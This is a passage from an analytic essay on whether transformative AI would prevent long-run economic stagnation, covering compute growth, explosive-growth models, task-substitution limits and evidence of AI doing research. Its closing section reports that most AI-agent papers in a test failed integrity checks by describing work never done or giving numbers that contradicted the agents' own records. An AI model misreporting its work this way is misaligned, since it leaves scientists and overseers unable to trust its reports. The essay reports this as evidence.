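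Growth in computing power may slow long before the population peaks. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning and use. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. On these estimates, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035 instead of 2030. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be smaller than it estimates. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* describes a larger effect, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the increase of the past six years would then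 take another 20 to 25 years.

Slow economic growth would then make it hard for AI investment to recover. Once AI's share of the economy stops rising, spending on AI can grow no faster than output. Cheaper chips would help, but improving them has required more and more research.

An ageing world might make capital cheaper, though. Benzell and colleagues simulated the world economy using the UN's 2024 population projections and found that the return on investment fell from 5.9 percent in 2017 to 1.6 percent in 2100. Older people hold a lot of savings that need to be invested, so a government or company could raise money cheaply to build data centres. But the simulation treats ordinary productivity growth as given, so it leaves out the shortage of ideas that would cause stagnation. Cheap capital would also do little to help a field that had run out of promising approaches.

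The feedback probably affects how long stagnation lasts more than whether it begins. Most of the probability in AI timelines falls in the next few decades, when the research workforce will probably still be growing. By the time a shrinking workforce and a sluggish economy could delay AI, either AI will have arrived or something else will already have delayed it.

### What a falling yearly chance does to the total

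If transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of 2 percent a year, the chance that it has not arrived after n years is e^(−0.02n). For the 34 years from 2026 to 2060, that is e^(−0.68), or 51 percent. For the 74 years to 2100, it is e^(−1.48), or 23 percent.

If economic growth slows and the arrival rate of TAI halves after 2060, the years from 2060 to 2100 contribute 0.4 to the exponent instead of 0.8, so the chance of no TAI by 2100 is e^(−1.08), or 34 percent. If the rate drops to zero in 2060, the chance stays at 51 percent. The last two columns combine these figures with Lifland's and MacAskill's estimates of the chance of stagnation without TAI.

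| Yearly chance after 2060 | No AI by 2100 | Overall stagnation, using Lifland's 25 percent | Overall stagnation, using MacAskill's 52 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 23 percent | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| 1 percent | 34 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent |
| 0 | 51 percent | 13 percent | 26 percent |

Forecasters who hold these three views make the same predictions about AI up to 2060, but the most pessimistic thinks stagnation is more than twice as likely as the most optimistic does. Asking them about AI in the 2030s or 2040s would not reveal this difference.

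Current timelines put more of their probability on early dates, so the effect on them is smaller. If the yearly chance of AI arriving halved after 2060, the three-forecast average for 2100 would rise from 9 percent to about 13 percent. If AI could not arrive after 2060, the average would be 19 percent. Even these increases may be too large. The yearly chance in a published timeline often falls already because its author allowed for a stall in progress, and lowering it again for the same reason would count the stall twice.

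### Why the remaining No-AI futures are different

So far, the 25 and 52 percent figures have stayed fixed while the chance of AI changed, but the earlier swap of timelines gave a reason to doubt that they should. A more optimistic timeline mostly removes futures in which AI merely takes a long time. Among the remaining futures without timely AI, a larger share are therefore ones in which something blocks it, such as a long war, a lasting ban or a technical dead end. This selection effect can change the conditional probability of stagnation even without new evidence about population or ideas.

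For example, suppose stagnation has a 40 percent chance if AI is late and an 80 percent chance if something blocks it. The first column of the table uses the 67 percent chance of no TAI that Lifland attributes to MacAskill, and the second uses Lifland's own 20 percent. Each column's split between late and blocked AI is made up.

| | 67 percent chance of no TAI | 20 percent chance of no TAI |
|---|---|---|
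| AI is merely late | 47 percent | 5 percent |
| Something blocks AI | 20 percent | 15 percent |
| Stagnation if there is no TAI | 52 percent | 70 percent |
| Stagnation overall | 35 percent | 14 percent |

MacAskill's overall estimate falls only to 14 percent here, compared with 10 percent in the earlier swap, because the remaining futures are worse on average.

The effect could also go the other way, depending on what blocks AI. If stagnation had a 60 percent chance when AI was merely late and a 33 percent chance when something blocked it, the probability of stagnation given no TAI would still be 52 percent in the 67 percent column. With a 20 percent chance of no TAI, that conditional probability would fall to about 40 percent and the overall probability of stagnation to 8 percent.

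Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons AI investment might fall below its trend before 2030, including a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. A decades-long energy shortage would hold back the rest of the economy as well as AI, making stagnation more likely. The effect of regulation is harder to judge because it depends on what is restricted. A ban aimed only at AI that replaces researchers could leave scientists with excellent tools, while a society that restricted new technology in general would probably grow slowly whatever happened to AI. A war that killed billions of people would also block AI, but it would count as a catastrophe rather than stagnation.

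A loss of investor confidence might not last long enough to matter. A commenter on the writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter accepted that a lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but pointed out that share prices can crash without investment falling much. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* raises the possibility that a crash would be evidence that AI was further off than investors had believed. In that case, the loss of money would be partly a symptom of a technical obstacle that new funding might not remove.

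Technical dead ends are probably the strongest reason to expect the conditional probability to rise. If decades of heavy investment failed to produce AI researchers, that would be some evidence that large advances are hard to achieve in general, which is also part of the theory of stagnation.

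## What the explosive-growth analyses say follows from advanced AI

MacAskill and Lifland both treat stagnation as impossible once AI takes over research, but neither explains in detail why growth would continue. The most thorough analyses of the subject examine whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year. This matters for stagnation too, because if AI workers tend to push growth towards 30 percent, only a very strong constraint could bring it close to zero.

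### Why AI workers could make growth accelerate

Davidson's argument depends on accumulable inputs, the inputs to production that rise when output rises. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can use more of its output to build them. People were accumulable too until birth rates fell in richer countries around 1880. AI workers would make labour accumulable again, because companies could buy as much of it as they could afford.

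A short formula shows why this matters so much. Let X be the total quantity of inputs that output can buy, and suppose that output is Y = X^m. If m is 1, doubling these inputs doubles output. If m is more than 1, doubling them more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. When the economy invests a fixed share s of its output, X rises by sY each year. Output grows m times as fast as X, at a rate of m · s · Y/X. Because X equals Y^(1/m), this becomes:

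growth of output = m · s · Y^(1 − 1/m)

If m is 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant. If m is below 1, the growth rate falls as the economy gets bigger. If m is above 1, it rises, so each year's growth makes the next year's faster.

Ideas can raise m above 1. Because ideas are non-rival, doubling the number of factories and workers should double output without any new designs, and better designs would increase output further. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, an Epoch AI review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much ideas add. If λ is 1, m is the return to the physical inputs that output can buy, plus λ/β from the growth equation. Based on data from Bloom and colleagues, λ/β is about 0.32.

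| Period | Physical inputs that output can buy | Return to those inputs | m, with ideas added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Tools and people, but not land | 1 minus land's share | Above 1 if land's share was below 0.32 |
| Since about 1880 | Machines | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| With AI workers | Machines and labour | 1 | 1.32 |

The first row applies a modern estimate to the distant past, so it is only a guide. The other two rows matter more for stagnation. They already allow for ideas getting harder to find, which makes growth fade in the No-AI branch. With AI workers, growth still accelerates, even if shortages of land or energy cut the return to physical inputs from 1 to 0.7.

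With m at 1.32, growth accelerates slowly at first. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18 percent, for example from 3 to 3.5 percent a year. An economy growing at 3 percent would take about 124 years to reach 30 percent, compared with about 28 years for one starting at 10 percent and seven for one starting at 20 percent. Whether growth becomes explosive by 2100 therefore depends largely on how far it jumps when AI first replaces workers.

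Erdil and Besiroglu estimated this jump using a model with no technological progress at all. Growth in the model comes only from building more machines and more AI workers:

annual growth = 1,262 · s · c^(−0.7)

Here s is again the share of output invested, and c is the cost in dollars of enough computing to do one person's work. The paper puts c at about $15,000, based on an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If a fifth of output is invested, growth is 30 percent a year.

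The result is very sensitive to the cost. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, growth falls to 6 percent, and chips wearing out, which this figure ignores, could easily cancel that growth. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference in cost amounts to a delay of about eight years. The estimate also leaves out robots, which many jobs would need.

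### How far history supports the argument

In the estimates Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years, and the second took about 500. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model of the old feedback loop to these data and got a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth.

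Davidson did not accept that date, because Roodman's model assumes that more output still leads to more people. The model predicts faster growth since 1960 than the world has had, as one would expect if that assumption no longer held. Davidson also built a simpler model, which draws future changes in the growth rate at random from the changes recorded each time GWP rose by 60 percent. It gave a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2093 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens. The two medians are fifty years apart, which is a good reason not to rely on extrapolation alone.

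The economist Michael Kremer found more direct evidence for the feedback loop. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and ranked them by their technology in 1500. The ranking exactly matched the order of their populations in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that other differences may explain some of the ranking. Eurasia, for example, seems to have started with better plants and animals for farming.

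Most research on very long-run growth favours another explanation, that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution raised growth. If so, history gives less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again. The early data are too poor to settle the matter, and Davidson concluded that both the feedback loop and a one-off change probably played a part.

### How Davidson reached his probabilities

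Davidson's best-known figure is a probability of more than 10 percent for explosive growth this century. He multiplied a probability of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability of more than one third that such AI leads to explosive growth. All three numbers are lower bounds, and his actual estimates, in Appendix G of the report, are considerably higher.

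Davidson judged that a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top-quality employee could do remotely, would be enough for explosive growth, assuming such AI would soon solve robotics too. He then combined three sources to estimate how likely a virtual worker was by 2080, a date he chose to leave time for growth to build up.

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimates of computing needs, as Davidson adjusted them | 50 percent | 0.70 |
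| Surveys of AI researchers | 45 percent | 0.15 |
| His own comparison with earlier technologies | 15 percent | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44 percent, which he rounded to 45.

Davidson then considered whether AI that could replace any worker would tend to cause explosive growth. He gave 80 percent to theories in which new ideas are the main source of growth, because these imply explosive growth with realistic numbers. Several other theories imply it too, so he raised the figure to 90 percent. He then lowered it to 80 percent because economists have never been able to test these theories in a world where machines can replace all labour.

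He also saw a 25 percent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but admitted he had done very little research on this. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if AI arrives in time. He would have said about 75 percent if he had chosen the number directly.

Multiplying 45 percent by 60 percent gives 27 percent. Other routes, such as brain emulation, add about one point, and Davidson rounded the total to 30 percent. His estimates all concern world income per person, and together they add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.

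| Growth in world income per person this century | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30 percent a year for more than ten years | 30 percent |
| Never explosive, but above 5 percent for more than twenty years | 8 percent |
| Average of 1.5 to 5 percent | 25 percent |
| Average below 1.5 percent | 40 percent |

Davidson did not consider these numbers robust. He wrote that on a different day he might have put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60 percent. He was more confident that explosive, steady and slowing growth should each get a probability above 10 percent.

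He gave slow growth a 40 percent chance, mainly because of futures without a virtual worker. He put the chance of slow growth in those futures at 65 percent, which is the 75 percent he gave the theory that links growth to population, minus 10 points because weaker AI might still speed growth up. He also allowed for slow growth after a virtual worker arrives, mostly in the 20 percent of cases where AI has no tendency to cause explosive growth.

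In his companion piece, Davidson gave a probability of at least 25 percent that the world economy will be doubling only about every fifty years by 2100. This is compatible with the 40 percent because the 25 percent is a minimum and refers to total output late in the century, whereas the 40 percent refers to average growth in income per person. Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30 percent as his probability of explosive growth given advanced AI, but in Appendix G it is the overall probability, and the conditional one is 60 percent.

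The 45 percent estimate for AI by 2080 is the most outdated. The average of the Kokotajlo, Ord and Metaculus forecasts implies about 87 percent by that year, though for somewhat different kinds of AI. If Davidson's 60 percent still holds, the overall chance of explosive growth rises to about 52 percent.

### Nine objections and their replies

The 25 percent probability Davidson gives to an unforeseen bottleneck covers many possibilities. Erdil and Besiroglu separately judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, assuming AI could do most or all human work.

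| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world | 10–33 percent |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land more than 50-fold | 10–33 percent |
| Automation happens too slowly | Full automation should follow AI's first large economic effects within 30 to 40 years | 10–33 percent |
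| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep something like a quarter of all tasks | 10–33 percent |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past revisions of GDP show no consistent bias | 10–33 percent |
| Research is harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could raise output without new ideas | 1–10 percent |
| People prefer services from other people | Output could rise eightfold even if a quarter of tasks stayed human | 1–10 percent |
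| Earlier inventions did not speed growth up | None of them made labour accumulable | 1–10 percent |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are many orders of magnitude away | 1–10 percent |

Erdil and Besiroglu draw on history in their reply on regulation. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got both out, and the government eventually gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu expect control of AI to resemble the patchy control of nuclear arms more than the regulation of nuclear power, which has held back its industry. They reason that AI offers military advantages as well as enormous wealth, and that better algorithms will keep making it cheaper to train in secret. The British case is an imperfect guide because Britain was trying to keep a technology for itself, whereas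 governments worried about AI could agree to restrain it together.

Investment could also be too slow for explosive growth, because factories and power stations take years to build. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years, so 30 percent growth would require capital to expand roughly twice as fast as anything on record. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investment and a working factory reduce growth only slightly in their model. AI would also help with construction. Even so, the whole world would have to roughly double the record at once, which seems a stronger reason for doubt than their brief treatment suggests.

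If the nine objections were independent, they would be more damaging together than they appear in the table. Suppose each objection in the 10–33 percent group has a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, and each in the 1–10 percent group has a 5 percent chance. The chance that none of them prevents it is 0.8^5 × 0.95^4, or about 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not given such AI (33 to 66 percent on their scale) and called any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low.

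They justify the higher figure by arguing that the objections are correlated. If large numbers of very capable AI systems are good at solving problems in general, they will probably find ways around shortages, slow construction and difficult research. If they are not, several obstacles will probably remain at once. This is plausible, but the overall judgement then depends heavily on a correlation nobody has measured.

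Most of the obstacles raised as objections would prevent explosive growth without causing stagnation. If automation raised output 10,000-fold but took eighty years, growth would average about 12 percent a year. Land might not run short until the economy was dozens of times bigger. Davidson guessed that if an unforeseen bottleneck did arise, there was a four-in-five chance that growth would pass 5 percent first. Regulation is the clearest exception, because a strict enough ban could leave growth where it would have been without AI.

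### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates the whole process year by year. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of tasks and to supply more digital workers for each one. This raises output, and the economy invests part of the gain in more compute. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, saw its main contribution as combining AI development, automation and economic growth in one framework.

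Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027 in the model's default scenario. According to Epoch AI, the model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is about half of what the world's workers earn in a year, and fifty times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project.

These figures are so high partly because the model replaces competing companies and governments with a single imaginary planner, who sets investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the default version, the planner also knows exactly how much computing full automation will take. Real investors don't know this, and they can't expect to capture all the benefits. Users can add both problems to the simulation, and each reduces investment. The 2027 figure is plainly wrong as a forecast,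 since the world economy is now growing at about 3 percent, but it is more useful as an estimate of what would happen if people acted on complete confidence in AI.

The commentary *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, so it cannot answer the questions that matter most if AI does not take off quickly. The GATE paper acknowledges that the model leaves out regulation and the supply of training data, and both omissions probably make growth look too fast. But the model also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which probably makes growth look too slow. All of its acceleration comes from building more machines and digital workers. Models of this kind usually predict that growth levels off at a high rate after full automation, and discoveries by AI scientists could push that rate higher.

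### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. In the older survey that Davidson cites, no respondent gave even a 10 percent chance to income growth averaging more than about 6 percent a year up to 2100. That survey's questions did not mention AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked about it directly. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the newer survey collected forecasts for the United States between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

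The typical respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the usual official and private forecasts are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The economists expected 2.5 percent growth even though they gave, on average, a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, as InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports. They gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

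Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent. That would make the economy $54.7 trillion by 2050, 25 percent larger than the $43.7 trillion the same economists otherwise expected. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth almost ten times as fast is about as likely as not. Some of the difference comes from the scenario the economists were given, in which AI is better than people at many tasks by 2030 but may still be unable to do others. But the forecasts run to 2050, so AI would have twenty more years to learn the rest.

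Published estimates of AI's effects vary widely. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites two estimates for the next decade that use much the same method. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and got 0.7 points. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a forecast that AI could raise productivity by 15 percent over about ten years, or 1.4 percent a year. That forecast leaves out outdoor and physical work. The research organisation RAND simulated the economy up to 2045 and found that growth averaged 3.8 percentage points a year more when society embraced AI agents than when it limited AI to tools.

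AI does not slow growth in any of these estimates, but they differ on how much growth it would add. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of this difference to disagreement over how much the tasks AI cannot do limit the value of those it can.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats production as a long list of essential tasks. If AI automates a fixed set of tasks, growth rises for a time and then falls back, because the remaining tasks limit what the economy can produce. Growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading to more tasks, and it can become explosive if AI eventually takes over every task in production and research.

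The strength of the limit depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose output needs two tasks and σ is 0.5. One standard formula is then:

output = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two tasks. If both are 2, output is 1. If AI makes *a* infinite, output rises only to 2, because *b* has not changed. With a lower σ, the gain is smaller. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

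Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. With that value, they calculate that making AI infinitely productive at all the mental work that now accounts for a third of GDP would raise output by only 18 percent. This assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the gain would be nearer 80 percent.

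To estimate how quickly automation might spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several American industries and judge what share of each task machines did in different past years. On these estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped spreading in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic, and their results depend heavily on it. When they halve ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation spread, the lower bound on the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

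They then simulated two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the same rate as they have across private business, and growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer applies by then.

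Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than even the faster simulation assumes. The essay gives that simulation's result for 2040 as 13 percent, apparently from a later draft of the simulation paper, so the simulation results are still changing. The researchers who ran the simulations describe the two futures as extremes and expect the truth to lie somewhere between them.

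Erdil and Besiroglu had already replied to the general argument about weak links. In their version, if AI does the automated tasks almost without limit and everyone moves to the others, output rises by a factor of:

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here f is the share of tasks left to people. With f at 10 percent and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold. The value of σ comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which put it between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti fairly object that those studies partly pick up automation itself, and that tasks may be much harder to substitute for one another than machines are for workers. Even with σ at 0.3, though, output rises about 27-fold. Spread over ten years, that is 39 percent growth a year, and over fifty years about 7 percent. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as the value of σ. So does the supply of computing power, because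 output could not rise more than tenfold if AI only multiplied the work done on each task by ten.

The two analyses reach different conclusions, but in both, the biggest gains come last, when AI removes the final bottlenecks. Slow growth during the early decades of automation would therefore be weak evidence that AI had failed.

One assumption in Jones and Tonetti's simulations matters more for stagnation than for explosive growth. They let the population grow by 1 percent a year forever, although demographers expect it to peak this century. When the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, their model gives this long-run growth rate:

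growth = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, and Φ measures the combined strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and investment. The formula holds only when Φ is below 1. In the private-business future Φ is 0.95, so growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but it still depends on population growth. If the population stopped growing, economic growth would eventually fall to zero, though probably very slowly because 0.95 is so close to 1. In the computer-industry future Φ is about 2, and growth accelerates even with a constant population.

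Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which AI never learns to do 3 percent of tasks. Growth rises at first, but eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. That is stagnation by most of the thresholds used so far, even though the world would have highly capable AI and be far richer than today. Jones and Tonetti chose the 3 percent as an illustration and the 0.5 percent by introspection, so neither number is a finding. If automation continued at its past pace, the slowdown would come late. In the private-business simulation, growth over the next 75 years is indistinguishable whether or not AI eventually learns those tasks.

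## How much research AI must do, and be allowed to do, to prevent stagnation

The dispute over weak links is mostly about whether growth could reach 30 percent a year, but preventing stagnation requires much less growth than that. With β at 2 and λ at 1 in the growth equation, research effort has to grow twice as fast as technology. If the number of human researchers also falls by 1 percent a year, AI has to make up for that loss by increasing the research done per remaining researcher.

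| Growth in technology | Required growth in total research effort | Required growth in research per human researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| 2 percent | 4 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 percent | about 60 percent | about 61 percent |

The last row is approximate. The exact increase in effort is 69 percent a year, because 1.3² is 1.69. In the first row, growth levels off at 0.5 percent instead of falling to zero.

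If each researcher's productivity rises by 2 percent a year, it will be about 4.5 times as high after 75 years, and if it rises by 5 percent a year, about 40 times as high. A 20-fold rise in total research effort would keep growth at 2 percent over those 75 years, but it would support 30 percent growth for less than six years.

Other plausible values of λ and β give much the same answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, and assumes that research effort growing by 4 percent a year has produced productivity growth of 1.25 percent. Keeping productivity growth at that rate still takes 4 percent more effort each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively assume that research effort will grow fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches the total effort of human researchers. They calculate that productivity would then rise about 50-fold, which is more than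 300 years of progress at the usual pace. They acknowledge that extra researchers might eventually have little to do but wait for experiments that have to run one after another. Such a limit could easily prevent a 50-fold rise in ten years while still allowing research to grow by 4 or 5 percent a year.

Another way to state this requirement is by the share of research tasks AI does. Suppose every research project needs the same mix of tasks, AI does a share x of them at negligible cost, and people move to the rest. Each person then completes 1/(1 − x) times as much research as before. For research per person to grow 2 percent a year, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink by 2 percent a year.

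| Years since the workforce began to shrink | AI's share of research if growth is to level off at 0.5 percent | AI's share if growth is to stay at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39 percent | 71 percent |
| 50 | 63 percent | 92 percent |
| 75 | 78 percent | 98 percent |

If AI took over just enough research to keep growth at the stagnation threshold of 0.5 percent, people would still do more than a fifth of today's research tasks after 75 years. To keep growth at 2 percent, AI would have to take over all but about a fortieth of them. AI could do a smaller share than the table shows if it also made people faster at the tasks they kept.

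Giving AI more research tasks might not always help, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models researchers who make discoveries by combining existing ideas. In its simulation, researchers combine the most distantly related ideas when AI does about 80 percent of the tasks. With more automation, they turn to safer combinations of closely related ideas, and past a certain point further automation slows the growth of knowledge. The result depends on the simulation's particular equations, so the 80 percent figure is only illustrative. If something similar happens in practice, it would matter most for keeping growth at 2 percent, because that requires AI's share of tasks to pass 80 percent after about 32 years.

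### One-time and continuing gains

If AI learned to do 90 percent of research tasks and then stopped improving, each researcher would get ten times as much done, but there would be no further gain. In the earlier worked example with a shrinking workforce, a tenfold rise in research effort today changes the equation for technology to:

A² = 1 + 40 × (1 − e^(−0.01t))

| Years from now | Growth, no AI | Growth, one tenfold gain | Technology, no AI | Technology, one tenfold gain |
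|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 percent | 20 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.83 percent | 1.6 percent | 1.37 | 3.14 |
| 50 | 0.47 percent | 0.72 percent | 1.60 | 4.09 |
| 75 | 0.30 percent | 0.43 percent | 1.76 | 4.70 |
| 100 | 0.21 percent | 0.28 percent | 1.88 | 5.13 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 6.40 |

People end up much richer, since the ceiling on technology rises from about 2.24 to about 6.4 times today's level. But growth still falls to 1.4 percent after 28 years instead of 8, and to 0.5 percent after 67 years instead of 47. The delay is about 20 years for any threshold below 2 percent. Even a millionfold gain would delay stagnation by only about 22 years, because a burst of discoveries uses up the easier ideas sooner.

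A one-time gain postpones stagnation for longer if it comes late. If the tenfold gain arrived 50 years into the decline, growth would jump from 0.47 to 4.7 percent and stay above 0.5 percent for another 59 years. That could prevent stagnation before 2100, though not permanently.

Lasting growth needs further gains. Gains of 5 percent a year, or tenfold every 46 years, keep growth at 2 percent. Gains of 2 percent a year, or tenfold every 115 years, keep it at 0.5 percent.

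Replacing every human researcher with AI would end the dependence on human population, but it would not prevent stagnation if the number of AI researchers then stayed the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress in AI. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research task, while greater efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the number of people available for the tasks AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and growth fades as it would with a fixed number of human researchers.

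Once AI does all research, the number of AI researchers has to grow by only 4 percent a year to support 2 percent growth. On a constant budget, the price of computing would have to halve about every 17 years, and it has been halving about every two and a half years. Even if chips became much harder to improve, a society that chose to keep investing would probably have enough AI researchers. This is the main reason to expect stagnation to be unlikely if transformative AI arrives.

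### Evidence that AI already does research

AI's most impressive research results so far are in mathematics. In September 2026, according to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Two months later, The Quantum Insider reported that, on the third day of a run, a start-up's research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Software has checked both proofs. Mathematicians had already stated both problems precisely, so the agents could check whether they had succeeded.

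At the leading AI companies, agents now do much of the routine research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 80 percent of the company's production code.

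*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, which is the closest figure to what the growth equation needs. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, this would be a fourfold gain in research effort. A fourfold gain in every field would equal 28 years of the 5 percent annual improvement, or 69 years of the 2 percent. But agents may be doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and OpenAI expects progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing.

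The agents are also better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's figures from November, which show that agents complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Few university laboratories could afford that, so for now it is too optimistic to assume that AI does its share of tasks at negligible cost.

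Research on AI is also unusually easy for AI to do, because most experiments run on computers. There is less evidence from the laboratory sciences. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News. But Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, in a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and experienced scientists might benefit more. Neither result shows how much AI speeds up discovery in a good laboratory, which a growth forecast depends on.

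### Open-ended research

In proofs, code and protein binding, a test can show whether an attempt worked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones, where a researcher has to decide what is worth asking and what would count as an answer. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think most evaluations of AI research measure only what is easy to check and so miss this gap.

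*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a test by CRUX, a project that runs evaluations of open-ended work. The CRUX team gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are very few, but the graders knew the questions better than an ordinary reviewer would have.

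*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test across more fields, including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at American national laboratories each described an unpublished follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper on it would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

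Many papers by people would probably also fail to meet every condition on a demanding expert's list, so that failure is forgivable. The integrity failures matter more for growth, because if 84 percent of an agent's papers contain false claims, a scientist has to check every paper, which uses up much of the time AI was supposed to save.

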